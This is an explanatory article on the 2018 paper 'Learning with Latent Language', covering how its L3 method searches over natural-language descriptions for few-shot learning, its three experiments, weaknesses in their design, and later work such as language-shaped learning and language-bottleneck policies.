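# "Learning with Latent Language" (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2018) and natural language as a representation for learned models

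## What did the paper propose, and how does the method work?

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples, such as seeing four pictures that share a pattern and then judging whether a fifth has it too. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2018) introduced a few-shot learning method of the same name, abbreviated L3. The method searches for an English sentence that describes the task and then makes its predictions from that sentence, whereas most other methods adjust numerical weights until they fit the examples. All three researchers were at the University of California, Berkeley, where Jacob Andreas was completing a doctorate under Dan Klein. They released a preprint in November 2017 and presented the paper in June 2018 at NAACL, a major conference on computational linguistics.

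The tasks need not involve language. In one of the paper's three test domains, the input is an image and the output is a yes or a no. The other two are string editing and a treasure-hunting game. The system uses language to store what it has learned. A sentence such as "a red shape above a circle", called a description below, replaces the list of numbers that an ordinary neural network would use. The authors claimed that this makes learned models more accurate and easier to understand.

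### Why five examples are too few

The usual way to train a network $f$ is to pick the weights $\eta$ that give the smallest total error on the training examples:

$$\arg\min_{\eta} \sum_{(x,y)} L(f(x;\eta),\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer, and $L$ is a loss function, whose value grows as the prediction gets worse. A low loss on the examples is good evidence of a low loss on new inputs when there are many thousands of examples, but poor evidence when there are only five. The survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019) calls this the core issue of few-shot learning. The loss on the examples can be far from the true expected loss, so the best-fitting model overfits, which means it learns accidental features of the examples along with the pattern.

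The image models in the L3 paper use vectors of 512 numbers. A classifier with one free weight per number has 512 weights to set from only five images. Some setting of the weights will almost always label all five correctly, even if the labels are random. Many other settings will fit those five images equally well but disagree about a sixth, so something besides the examples has to narrow the choice.

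Andreas and colleagues started from two existing ways of narrowing the set of possible hypotheses. One is program synthesis, which searches through short programs in a formal language, such as regular expressions (patterns for finding and replacing text). Few short programs fit five examples by accident, so one that fits has a fair chance of being right. But a person must first design the primitives from which every learnable program is built. This is reasonable for text editing but close to hopeless for vision, since nobody can write down the pixel operations that define "small dog".

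The other way is to borrow structure from related tasks. Multitask learning splits the weights into a shared set $\eta$, which the system fits across many tasks, and a smaller set $\theta$ for each task. Only $\theta$ has to change for a new task. Meta-learning trains one network to take in the examples and predict the answer directly, with no separate fitting stage. Neither approach needs hand-built primitives, but both use a vector of real numbers in place of a program. People can't interpret this vector, and it is still flexible enough to overfit to five examples.

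Andreas, Klein and Levine wanted a task representation as compact and expressive as a program that a system could still learn from data. They proposed replacing $\theta$ in the multitask setup with a sentence $w$.

### The algorithm

L3 begins with a language-learning phase, which trains two networks on a large collection of tasks. Each task comes with examples and a description written by a person or generated from a grammar.

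The interpretation model takes an input and a description and returns a prediction. Training it means solving

$$\arg\min_{\eta} \sum_{i,j} L\big(f(x_j^{(i)};\eta, w^{(i)}),\; y_j^{(i)}\big)$$

where $i$ runs over tasks and $j$ over the examples within a task. Since the descriptions $w^{(i)}$ are already there in the data, only the shared weights $\eta$ need fitting. For images the model is simple:

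$$f(x;w) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{encode}(w)^{\top}\,\mathrm{rep}(x)\big)$$

A recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, turns the description into a vector. An image network turns the picture into another vector of the same length. The model multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, and the function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability that the picture fits the description. Two of the paper's baselines use the same formula and replace only the description vector. *Multitask* fits a free vector for each task, and *Meta* averages the image vectors of the examples. The comparison therefore tests whether a sentence is a better source for that vector than fitting or averaging.

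The proposal model works in the opposite direction, from examples to descriptions. In the tidier notation of Andreas (2018), in *Learning from Language*, the dissertation that restates the method, its training objective is

$$\arg\max_{\lambda} \sum_{i} \log q\big(w^{(i)} \mid x_1^{(i)}, y_1^{(i)}, \dots, x_n^{(i)}, y_n^{(i)};\, \lambda\big)$$

with $\lambda$ for the network's weights. This is more or less an image-captioning model, except that it captions a set of images and has to name what they have in common.

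Then comes the concept-learning phase. A new task arrives with a few examples and no description. The weights $\eta$ stay fixed, and the system looks for the string that gives the interpretation model the lowest loss:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w \in \Sigma^{*}} \sum_{j} L\big(f(x_j;\eta,w),\; y_j\big)$$

The symbol $\Sigma^{*}$ stands for the set of all possible strings. This step gives the method its name. In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that a model assumes but must infer because nobody observes it. The description of a new task is latent in this sense because nobody supplies it, at this stage or later.

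Searching $\Sigma^{*}$ is hard. Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Sentences can't be adjusted in tiny steps because there is nothing halfway between "above" and "below". Program synthesis can use the algebra of its formal language to rule out whole families of programs at once, but here any structure the sentences have is implicit in the weights of $f$. The system also can't try every string, since even the image dataset's vocabulary of just 30 words allows about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> strings of 12 words.

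So L3 samples. For each new task it does the following:

1. Draw a fixed number of candidate descriptions from the proposal model $q$ (10 for images, 100 for string editing).
2. Compute the interpretation model's total loss on the examples under each candidate.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.
4. Predict on new inputs with $f$ and that description.

The idea of training a network to generate candidates came from program synthesis, where Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, had trained one to write programs from input and output examples. The proposal model only has to produce one good description among its ten or hundred, because the method keeps the one that gives the interpretation model the lowest loss. In the treasure-hunting game, the agent starts with no examples, so the proposal model generates descriptions without them, and the method chooses by average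 reward instead of loss.

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) make it possible to use gradients again by replacing each description with a continuous vector. They improve the vector by gradient descent, then prompt a language model to describe what the high-scoring samples have in common. That last step requires a general-purpose language model, which L3 did not have, because its networks learned English only from the task descriptions.

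### A worked example, and a gap in the scoring rule

In an invented example, a new task consists of four images, all positive, and the proposal model has suggested three descriptions. For a positive image, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that $f$ assigns to "yes", so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0.

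| Candidate description | Probability of "yes" on each image | Summed log loss |
|---|---|---|
| a red shape above a circle (correct) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.79 |
| a blue cross left of a square (wrong) | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 4.24 |
| there is a shape (too broad) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.21 |

The method chooses correctly between the first two candidates. Only two of the four images contain a blue cross left of a square, and the score of 0.1 alone adds 2.30 to the loss.

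The third candidate, "There is a shape", causes a problem. It is true of all four images, so it gets the lowest loss and wins, but it is also true of nearly every other image the system will see. If half the new images match the real concept, a classifier built on this description accepts almost all of them and is right about half the time. *Learning with Latent Language* does not report this result, but it follows from the formula, because scoring on positive examples alone never penalises a description for covering too much. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, call the positive-only setting "especially tricky" for the closely related reason that the learner has no negatives to contrast with. String editing mostly avoids the difficulty because each example pairs an input with an exact output, which a vague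 description will not produce.

Bayesian models of human concept learning typically use the size principle to choose between concepts that fit the examples equally well. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, derive it from the assumption that examples are drawn at random from the concept. Any particular member is more likely to be drawn from a smaller concept, so the principle favors smaller concepts among those that fit. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, builds this into a descendant of L3 by dividing the probability of each example by the number of members in the concept. For example, "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 perfectly, so they would tie under L3's rule. But there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only 7 powers of two (counting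 1), so under the size principle the four examples are (50/7)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2,600, times as probable if the concept is "powers of two".

L3's formula has no such term, so the restraint probably comes from the proposal model, which learns to imitate the descriptions in its training data. In the image dataset, every description names a spatial relation between two objects, as *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) explains. A proposal model trained on these descriptions will almost never generate "there is a shape". But this restraint depends on the quality of the training descriptions, and it does little to settle finer cases. If the red shape is a square in all four images, the model could naturally propose either "a red shape above a circle" or "a red square above a circle", and the scoring rule provides no principled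 basis for choosing between them.

The image data may supply a second restraint, apparently by accident. The script that jayelm (2021) posted as *L3 ShapeWorld generation code* gives each task four matching images and a fifth that matches about half the time, in both training and testing. So the interpretation model learns from negatives, even though a new task has none. For each negative, the script takes a scene from another randomly chosen description without checking whether the scene also fits the original one. The broader the description, the more often a fitting image is labeled "no". If $f$ trains on these fifth images alone and learns the labels perfectly, its score for a fitting image should settle near $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the share of all scenes that the description fits. That is 0.95 for a description true of one scene in twenty, and 0.51 for one true of nineteen in twenty.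 At 0.51, the broad candidate's loss would be about 2.7, and the correct candidate would beat it. This doesn't help with kinds of description that were absent from $f$'s training, because its scores for those could be anything.

### Why natural language?

Andreas, Klein and Levine base their argument for using sentences on what people find easy to express. "Left of the circle" is easy to communicate, while the average saturation of the first five pixels in the third column is harder to communicate and relevant to hardly any useful task. If words and grammar have developed around the distinctions that matter to people, then restricting a learner to hypotheses that can be expressed in a sentence should steer it towards sensible ones before it has seen any examples.

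Andreas and colleagues also give more specific reasons for using natural language. Like the formal languages of program synthesis, it is discrete and compositional, and it has what they call a natural description length prior, a built-in preference for short descriptions. Because it is compositional, a system that can interpret "red", "above" and "circle" may be able to interpret a combination it has never seen. Unlike a formal language, it has meanings that a system can learn from data. Nobody can program a detector for small dogs by hand, but a system can learn what "small dog" means from captioned photographs, which are plentiful.

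L3's preference for short descriptions can come only from the proposal model, which will tend to give long strings low probability, because nothing in the loss rewards brevity. Later systems make this preference explicit. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose hypotheses about number concepts and then weight each one by $e^{-\text{word count}}$, so each additional word divides a hypothesis's prior probability by about 2.7. Such a preference guards against contorted descriptions that list the examples one by one. It doesn't guard against over-broad descriptions and may even favor them, since "there is a shape" is shorter than "a red shape above a circle".

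Andreas, Klein and Levine described L3 as the first approach they knew of to frame a general learning problem as optimisation over natural language strings. The claim is limited to general learning problems because earlier language-processing systems had already inferred hidden strings, for example in sentence compression. Other systems had used descriptions as an extra training signal or to guide a search for logical rules. Zhong and colleagues also credit the 2018 paper with being the first to learn in a hypothesis space of natural language strings, though Klein is an author of both papers. Ellis, who is an author of neither, likewise traces the use of language as an internal representation for nonlinguistic tasks to the latent-language framework. Ellis also notes that L3 commits to the single best-fitting description without recording how plausible the others were.

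## What did the three experiments find?

Andreas and colleagues used the *Multitask* and *Meta* baselines, which never see a description, to test whether language helps at all compared with ordinary multitask learning or meta-learning. They added *Meta+Joint* to test whether a sentence works better as the thing the system searches for than as an extra training signal. *Meta+Joint* works like *Meta*, except that the network must also learn to predict each training task's description. It does not use this ability on new tasks.

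L3 outperformed the baselines in all three domains. It beat the best baseline by 6 percentage points on images and by 14 on string editing, and it earned more reward in the treasure-hunting game. The 2017 preprint and the dissertation chapter that Andreas adapted from the conference paper report the same figures.

### Judging a fifth image

The image tasks come from ShapeWorld, a program that generates pictures of colored shapes with captions. Each picture contains four or five shapes. Two define the concept, as in "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse", and the rest are distractors. The shapes come in eight colors and eight kinds. The 2,643 distinct captions average 12 words and use a 30-word vocabulary. A grammar generated all of them, so this is the only one of the three experiments without human-written descriptions.

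The learner sees four images that fit the concept and judges a fifth, which fits half the time, so guessing scores 50%. Andreas and colleagues used 9,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Half of the validation and test tasks reuse a concept from training with fresh images, and the other half have a new concept. L3 draws 10 candidate descriptions for each task. The accuracies, in percent, were:

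| System | Test | Validation, all | Validation, old concepts | Validation, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | 59 | 57 | 64 | 49 |
| Meta | 64 | 62 | 63 | 62 |
| Meta+Joint | 64 | 66 | 63 | 69 |
| L3 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 72 |
| L3 with the true description supplied | 78 | 79 | 77 | 80 |

The six-point lead on the test set is probably not due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, but each system makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements, so the 95% margin is about three points. If the two systems' errors are independent, a six-point gap is nearly three standard errors. Mu and colleagues later regenerated the dataset with 4,000 test tasks and reimplemented both L3 and *Meta*. Both systems scored three to four points lower than in 2018, perhaps because the initialisation or the new data differed, but the gap between them was again six points.

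When the interpretation model receives the caption that the grammar wrote, it still gets 22% of the images wrong (last row of the table). L3 gets 30% wrong when it has to find its own description, so most of its errors would remain even if its search were perfect. One possible cause is the image network, which Andreas and colleagues took from a system trained on photographs and mostly left unchanged. Mu and colleagues doubted that features from such a network suit artificial pictures. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the script didn't check its "no" images.

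Andreas and colleagues conclude that standard networks are good at recognising new instances of familiar concepts but less reliable on new concepts, and that passing decisions through language helps with this. Among their baselines, only *Multitask* does clearly worse on new concepts. Its accuracy falls from 64% on old concepts to 49% on new ones, which is no better than guessing, as one would expect from fitting 512 free numbers to four positive images. *Meta* hardly drops, and *Meta+Joint* does six points better on new concepts than on old ones. The new concepts may be a little easier, because L3 also does better on them when it has the true description. On the new-concept half of the validation set, L3 leads *Meta+Joint* by three points over about 500 tasks, or roughly one standard error. The table is therefore decent evidence that L3 beats these baselines overall, but weak evidence that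 it has a special advantage on unfamiliar concepts.

The descriptions L3 chose rarely matched the true ones. Sometimes only the wording differed, as when it chose "a red cross is below a square" and the true description was "a square is above a red cross". In another task, the true description was "a circle is above a yellow circle", but L3 chose "a cyan circle is to the left of a rectangle". It still correctly rejected the fifth image, because the circle in its description was enough to rule the image out.

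### Editing a sixth word

In the string-editing tasks, the learner sees five words before and after a change and must make the same change to a sixth. Andreas and colleagues knew of no dataset that paired such examples with descriptions, so they made one. They generated random editing rules, applied them to dictionary words, and showed the results to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker had to transform a sixth word correctly, with hints such as "look at the vowels", before describing the rule. The dataset has 3,000 tasks for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

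The descriptions vary a great deal in quality, and the longest runs to 46 words. These four tasks come from the paper's appendix, with two of the five example pairs shown for each:

| Examples | L3's description | Worker's description | New word | L3's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wafer → ilafer, paneling → ilaneling | first consonant of a word is replaced with i l | leading consonant si replaced with i l | chaser | ilhaser | ilhaser |
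| pouching → punuching, stoplight → stunplight | change all o to u n | replace every o with u n | regulation | regulatinun | regulatiunn |
| homes → homq, lifeblood → lifqlood | where e appears, replace it and the following letter with q | e | gratuity | gratuity | gratuity |
| student → studennl, bedecks → bedecknl | drop last two and add n l | ending consonant is replaced with n l | initials | initialnl | initialnl |

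In the "regulation" task, L3 generated the right rule but the wrong answer. This can happen because the interpretation model is a neural network that writes the output letter by letter and is not guaranteed to follow the description exactly. For "initials", L3 produced the correct answer even though its rule was wrong. Dropping the last two letters and adding "nl", as the rule described, would give "initianl". For "gratuity", the worker had written only the letter "e", while L3's description gave the whole rule. But "gratuity" has no "e", so it is a poor test of whether L3 can apply the rule.

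An answer counts as correct only if the entire output matches. Copying the new word unchanged scores 18%, because some rules don't change it. On the test set, *Multitask* scored 50%, *Meta* 62%, *Meta+Joint* 59% and L3 76%. L3's 14-point lead over *Meta* is nearly five standard errors, by the same rough calculation as before. *Meta+Joint* learned considerably faster than the other systems but finished below *Meta*, so predicting descriptions during training did not improve final accuracy.

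L3 may have gained more here than on images because it draws 100 candidates instead of 10, and because a wrong rule is easier to detect from exact outputs than from positive example images.

Andreas and colleagues also varied the number of candidates and the kind of description. They had the regular expression behind every task, so they could train a second version of L3 that used these formal rules in place of English. The validation accuracies were:

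| Form of description | Proposal model's single best guess | Best of 100 samples | Description supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Meta) | 66 | – | – |
| Natural language | 66 | 80 | 75 |
| Regular expressions | 60 | 76 | 88 |

With a single guess, L3 scores 66%, the same as *Meta*. So on these tasks, using a single unchecked description works no better than averaging the examples' features. L3 gains another 14 points when it writes 100 descriptions and tests each against the five examples, and *Meta* has no comparable step.

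L3 does better with its own descriptions (80%) than with those written by people (75%). Andreas and colleagues point out that some of the workers' descriptions were useless, including a few along the lines of "I have no idea". L3 probably also benefits from its search, which keeps whichever sentence its own interpretation model can carry out best on the examples. A person could write a clear rule in words that the network handles badly.

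Regular expressions show the reverse pattern. They are always correct, so supplying them raises accuracy to 88%, but L3 scores only 76% when it infers them. The learned interpretation model seems to be the main obstacle, since it can both score candidates wrongly and misapply the one it selects. When Andreas and colleagues replaced it with software that executes regular expressions exactly, accuracy with inferred expressions rose to 90%. This version is essentially the earlier RobustFill approach to program synthesis. Andreas and colleagues accept that there is no reason to avoid an exact engine where one exists, but they argue for L3 on the grounds that it reaches 80% without one.

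Andreas, Klein and Levine also suggest that English gave better results than inferred regular expressions because the variety of human wording may keep the network from overfitting to particular strings. But the difference is only four points on 500 tasks, or about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

### Hunting for treasure

The third experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The agent moves around a small two-dimensional map, avoids water, and digs for treasure. Digging ends the episode and earns a reward only if the treasure is in the agent's cell. Within a task, the treasure always lies in the same position relative to the same landmark, for example one cell to the right of a triangle. Each episode starts at a random position on a randomly chosen map, so the triangle's location varies. The agent is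 not told which landmark to look for, and only the descriptions in the training data indicate that landmarks matter.

Andreas and colleagues adapted the maps and the human-written instructions from an existing navigation dataset. The adapted set has 446 distinct instructions and a vocabulary of 74 words. The original task only required the agent to reach the right cell, which random movement achieved fairly often. Adding the dig action forces the agent to commit to one cell.

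Each of the 250 training tasks came with instructions and an expert policy that goes straight to the treasure. The interpretation model learned to follow the written instructions by imitating the expert. The expert controlled most of the early episodes and the model gradually took over, so the model also got practice in situations that its own mistakes had caused.

The 50 test tasks came with neither instructions nor an expert. For each one, L3 did the following:

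1. The proposal model wrote 100 instructions.
2. The agent followed each instruction for ten episodes, making 1,000 episodes in total.
3. L3 kept the instruction with the highest average reward.
4. The agent continued to learn by policy gradient, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely.

The last step is fine-tuning, and it means that the agent's final behavior no longer depends on the sentence alone.

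#### Why sampling instructions helps

Reinforcement learning agents usually explore by adding randomness to their actions or their weights, so most of what they try is aimless. In an invented example, an agent on an open grid picks at random among four directions and digging. The treasure is three cells to the right and three cells up. The agent digs in the right place in only about one episode in 800, and it usually fails because it digs too early or wanders off. When it succeeds, it learns little, because the landmark will be somewhere else in the next episode and the same moves will fail.

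An agent following an instruction such as "reach the cell to the right of the triangle" makes a complete attempt to reach a specific place on every map. Ten episodes on different maps therefore test one rule about where the treasure is, whereas ten random walks would test only ten unrelated routes. The search also needs few samples if the proposal model has learned what instructions usually look like. If one in 30 of its instructions describes the right place, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 100 samples will do so.

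*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) applies this argument to agents built on large language models. The agents write a short strategy before they act, and the paper reports that varying the strategies leads to better exploration than varying the actions, which may differ only in where they tap the same button.

#### What the learning curves show

The experiment compares L3 with two baselines. *Multitask* trains on the same expert policies as L3 but represents each task with a learned vector instead of an instruction. For a new task, it uses policy gradient to find a suitable vector. *Scratch* learns every task separately.

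The curves plot average reward (maximum 3) over 100,000 steps in the environment. L3's reward stays low while it tries its 100 instructions, then rises sharply once it has chosen one. At that point its reward is already above *Multitask*'s but still short of the maximum, and fine-tuning quickly raises it further. The steps L3 spends testing instructions count towards its total, so in this respect the comparison is fair to the baselines.

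Andreas and colleagues think the shortfall before fine-tuning arose because the interpretation model had overfitted to the training maps. The instructions L3 chose were often good. In all six tasks shown in the appendix, its instruction is close to the human description. For example, L3 chose "reach cell to the right of the triangle" where the human wrote "reach square one right of triangle". These examples were not hand-picked, but they are few, and the paper gives no overall rate of agreement.

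### Weaknesses in the designs

All three domains are small and artificial. More importantly, Andreas and colleagues built every task around a short rule, which suits a method that searches for short descriptions. The experiments can't show how L3 would perform on tasks that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising a particular face.

L3 also had some help from the way the data was made. There were relatively few descriptions for string editing and treasure hunting, so Andreas and colleagues created more from templates. For example, they turned "replace first b with e" into "replace first CHAR1 with CHAR2", then filled in new letters to describe other tasks with the same kind of rule. They used the formal structure of every task to tell which tasks shared a kind of rule. *Multitask* and *Meta* use no descriptions, so they could not benefit from this information. Andreas and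 colleagues say that an automatic method for finding templates could have done the same, but they did not try one, and they report no results without the extra descriptions.

The baselines also have problems. *Meta+Joint* is meant to show what language contributes when used only as a training signal, but Mu and colleagues found that it used one network to process the examples and another to process the new image, and only the first learned to predict descriptions. The second overfitted, so the baseline probably understates what this kind of training can do. *Meta* was also not a leading method of its time. Well-known alternatives such as prototypical networks, which compare a new input with the average of each class, were not clearly defined for tasks with only positive examples and overlapping concepts, so Andreas and colleagues built their own baseline.

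For treasure hunting, Andreas and colleagues did not compare L3 with a meta-reinforcement-learning system, meaning one trained specifically to adapt quickly to new reward tasks. Two such methods already existed. RL² trains a network with a memory that carries over from one episode to the next, and MAML learns starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt to a new task. Andreas and colleagues argued that these methods complement L3, since RL² could help generate better instructions and MAML could help train the interpretation model. They may be right, but both methods also compete directly with L3, and either might have matched its improvement over *Multitask*.

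The paper also lacks a simpler control, in which *Multitask* would test the 250 vectors it learned in training and start from the best. L3 differs from *Multitask* both in using sentences and in trying 100 complete candidates before it settles on one. Without this control, the learning curves can't separate the benefit of language from the benefit of trying many ready-made behaviors.

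## Does forcing decisions through language improve learning?

L3 uses descriptions both at test time and during training. At test time, a sentence is the only thing it carries over from the examples to the new input. During training, the image network has to produce vectors that match the right captions and that the proposal model can turn into captions. This training probably makes the network represent color, shape and position more clearly, which could improve its predictions even if L3 never wrote a sentence about a new task. *Meta+Joint* was supposed to separate the two effects, but only one of its two networks learned from the descriptions, so we can conclude little from its poor results.

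### Keeping the training signal and dropping the sentence

Mu and colleagues repaired that baseline by using one image network for both the examples and the new image. Their method, language-shaped learning (LSL), trains the network to classify images and to support a description writer at the same time:

$$\arg\min_{\theta,\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLS}}(\theta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{j} \log g_{\phi}(w_j \mid \tilde{c}_n)\Big]$$

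The first term is the ordinary classification loss for an image network with weights $\theta$. In the second term, $\tilde{c}_n$ is the average of the image vectors for class $n$, and $g_\phi$ is a recurrent network trained to generate the class's descriptions $w_j$ from that average. It can do this well only if the image vectors encode the features that the descriptions mention, so minimizing the loss trains the image network to represent those features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

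At test time, LSL discards the description writer and compares the new image with the average of the example vectors. *Meta* predicts in the same way, so any difference in their performance must come from training.

Mu and colleagues tested the methods on ShapeWorld and on photographs of birds. In the bird task, the system sees one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and must say which species a new photograph shows. Guessing scores 20%. The training data covers 100 other species, with 20 crowdworker descriptions of each. The accuracies, in percent with 95% confidence intervals, were:

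| System | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60.6 ± 1.1 | 58.0 ± 1.0 |
| L3 | 66.6 ± 1.2 | 54.0 ± 1.1 |
| LSL | 67.3 ± 1.0 | 61.2 ± 1.0 |

On ShapeWorld, L3 and LSL score within the margin of error of each other. This held when Mu and colleagues trained the image networks from scratch. With a small network, L3 scored 62.3% and LSL 63.3%, and with a larger one they scored 67.9% and 68.8%. On birds, L3 does worse than a baseline trained without descriptions, while LSL does better than that baseline. LSL is also up to 50 times faster at test time because it doesn't generate and score descriptions.

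L3 probably does poorly on birds because it has to describe new species after learning English from about 2,000 captions. Some of its descriptions got colors wrong or were barely grammatical. Mu and colleagues varied the number of captions per species from 1 to 60 and found that LSL gained little beyond 20, whereas L3 needed far more captions than LSL even to approach *Meta*'s performance. Sampling more than ten descriptions per species at test time did not noticeably help L3.

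Mu and colleagues also altered the captions to test which parts LSL uses. Keeping only the color words, or removing only those words, helped less than using the full captions. Shuffling the words within each caption hurt performance on birds but surprisingly little on ShapeWorld, even though "a red shape above a circle" loses its meaning when the words are out of order. They suggest that the network can often infer the spatial relation from the images once it has learned which shapes matter. When they swapped captions between tasks, LSL did no worse than *Meta* on birds, but its performance fell on ShapeWorld.

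The word-order result casts some doubt on the 2018 paper's explanation of why L3 generalises better, which is that sentences state explicitly how a concept is built from its parts. On the same kind of images, LSL gets the same benefit largely from which words are paired with which task.

### Why string editing is a different case

Mu and colleagues conclude that L3's advantage probably comes from the effect of language on the image network, and that passing predictions through a sentence is unnecessary "at least for the kinds of visual tasks explored here". Their results show that better features are enough to match L3 on ShapeWorld, but not quite that L3 itself works this way, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. A more direct check would be to classify by averaging the example vectors from L3's trained image network, ignoring the descriptions.

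The string-editing results are harder to explain by features alone. L3's accuracy rose from 66% to 80% when it chose among 100 descriptions instead of using one. Both versions have the same weights and therefore the same features, so the gain must come from searching over descriptions.

This is consistent with the bird results. Searching through more candidate descriptions helps only if the examples are enough to separate good descriptions from bad ones, and a single photograph is a very weak test.

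It's less clear that the candidates need to be in English. With regular expressions, the same search gave a slightly larger gain, 16 points. Perhaps any set of ready-made hypotheses would work, including ones that people can't read.

An experiment could settle this by training three string editors on the same tasks:

1. An LSL-style editor that learns to predict descriptions in training but uses none at test time.
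2. L3, with one description and with 100.
3. An editor that draws 100 vectors from a learned probability distribution over tasks, tries each on the five examples and keeps the best.

If the first editor reached about 80%, better features would be enough to explain the result. If only the second and third did, the benefit would come from search, and language would be one option among several. The results would favor sentences specifically only if L3 beat both. The first editor would need careful design, because an example consists of two words and a new input of only one. The 2018 design encodes them with different networks, which would repeat the flaw in *Meta+Joint*. Using a single network to encode individual words in both places would avoid the problem. Neither paper reports a comparison between L3 and these editors.

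### Rules that guide a policy without replacing it

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, including Andreas, 2024) uses language more loosely and needs no human-written descriptions. After an agent practises a task, a language model compares the agent's best and worst episodes and writes a rule that separates them, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH". The agent then learns a new policy guided by the rule, and the cycle repeats.

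For simple agents, the method changes Q-learning, which keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The update is:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s_{t+1},a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\pi_{\mathcal{L}}$ is the probability that a language model, given the rule, assigns to each action. (The paper prints $s_t$ in the last term, though $s_{t+1}$ would make more sense.) The term with $\lambda$ is the only change from the standard method.

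Suppose the rule is to go south on red. In a red cell, the language model might give south a probability of 0.97 and each other direction 0.01. The logarithms are about −0.03 and −4.6, so the rule strongly favors south. In a white cell, where the rule doesn't apply, all four directions get 0.25, so their logarithms are equal and the choice depends only on the table. At the end of each round, the agent chooses its action using the table, which reflects both the rule and the agent's own experience.

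#### Mazes

The main test uses random seven-by-seven mazes. About half of the cells where the best move is south are red, and about half of the cells where the best moves are north and then east are blue. Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, writes a new rule every five episodes. Srivastava and colleagues compared this agent with ordinary Q-learning, which doesn't take color as input, and with a linear model that does.

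In the first maze, the agent with rules learned no faster than an ordinary Q-learning agent. In a second maze with a different layout but the same color code, it learned faster than both alternatives. By the end, every rule included the fact that red means south, and 60% included the harder meaning of blue. When Srivastava and colleagues changed what the colors meant, all of the rules captured the new meaning of red and half captured the new meaning of blue, while the linear model failed to recover.

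A language model that followed the final rules without a Q-table never solved the maze within the time limit. The rules assign moves to colors. Some also give a move for white cells, such as going east, but the right move there depends on where the walls are. Describing the full route would take a long and useless sentence, but the agent can learn it by walking around. The rule therefore only has to express the part of the policy that stays the same from one maze to the next, and the table can hold the rest. L3's treasure hunter split learning in a similar way, choosing an instruction first and then fine-tuning its weights.

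#### Do the rules have to be right?

To test whether the content of the rules matters, Srivastava and colleagues gave some agents corrupted rules, for example by labeling high-reward episodes as low-reward before the language model saw them. In a two-player number game, agents with real rules earned an average reward of 0.63 after 500 episodes, compared with 0.21 for agents with corrupted rules. After 6,000 episodes the averages were 0.96 and 0.80, so experience eventually made up for much of the effect of the corrupted rules. In a task where one model describes a bird and another draws it, real rules raised the score for getting the colors right from 1.69 to 2.93, while corrupted rules lowered it to 1.43.

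The experiments with corrupted rules show that bad rules harm learning, but they are a weak test of whether language is the best way to convey good ones. In the number game, as in the first maze, an agent with no rules learned about as fast as one with real rules. In the second maze, ordinary Q-learning was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the language model, it had no access to the colors. A fairer comparison would be a Q-learner that stores a numerical preference for each color and carries it to the next maze. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a nonlinguistic bottleneck. They argue that learned codes become meaningful only after training on many versions of a task, whereas a language model can write a usable rule after just one.

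#### A robot and some human players

The robot experiment tests whether rules can help an agent learn something its language model would not predict. A robot arm has to lift a heavy paper bag off a shelf without tearing it. The vision-language model Molmo suggests grasping the handles, which is sensible for a light bag but not for this one. The robot therefore has to learn where to grasp from a reward, which is 0 for a successful lift, −100 for missing the bag, and otherwise somewhere in between, depending on the strain on its shoulder joint. A separate controller, trained on 50 demonstrations, moves the arm.

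Over 20 runs, the agent with rules reached a higher average reward than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, one with corrupted rules, and one that always followed Molmo's first suggestion. Its rules moved towards advice such as "Grasp the bottom of the object". It also learned faster with a new bag in a new place.

People could use the rules too. Srivastava and colleagues asked 50 students to solve a maze after receiving a rule from a similar maze, a picture of that maze's best route, or no help. The students with a rule needed the fewest steps, probably because most of the arrows in the picture applied only to the old maze. In another study, 20 crowdworkers reconstructed images faster and more accurately from descriptions that followed a learned rule. In a third, 12 people described birds for an image generator, and those who received rules got better results for species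 and color, though this finding is tentative because each group had only six people.

### Language models as proposers and judges

L3 needed thousands of described tasks to learn to propose and interpret descriptions. A modern language model can do both when prompted. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery, reports that most methods for generating hypotheses in natural language now rely on prompting because large specialised datasets are scarce.

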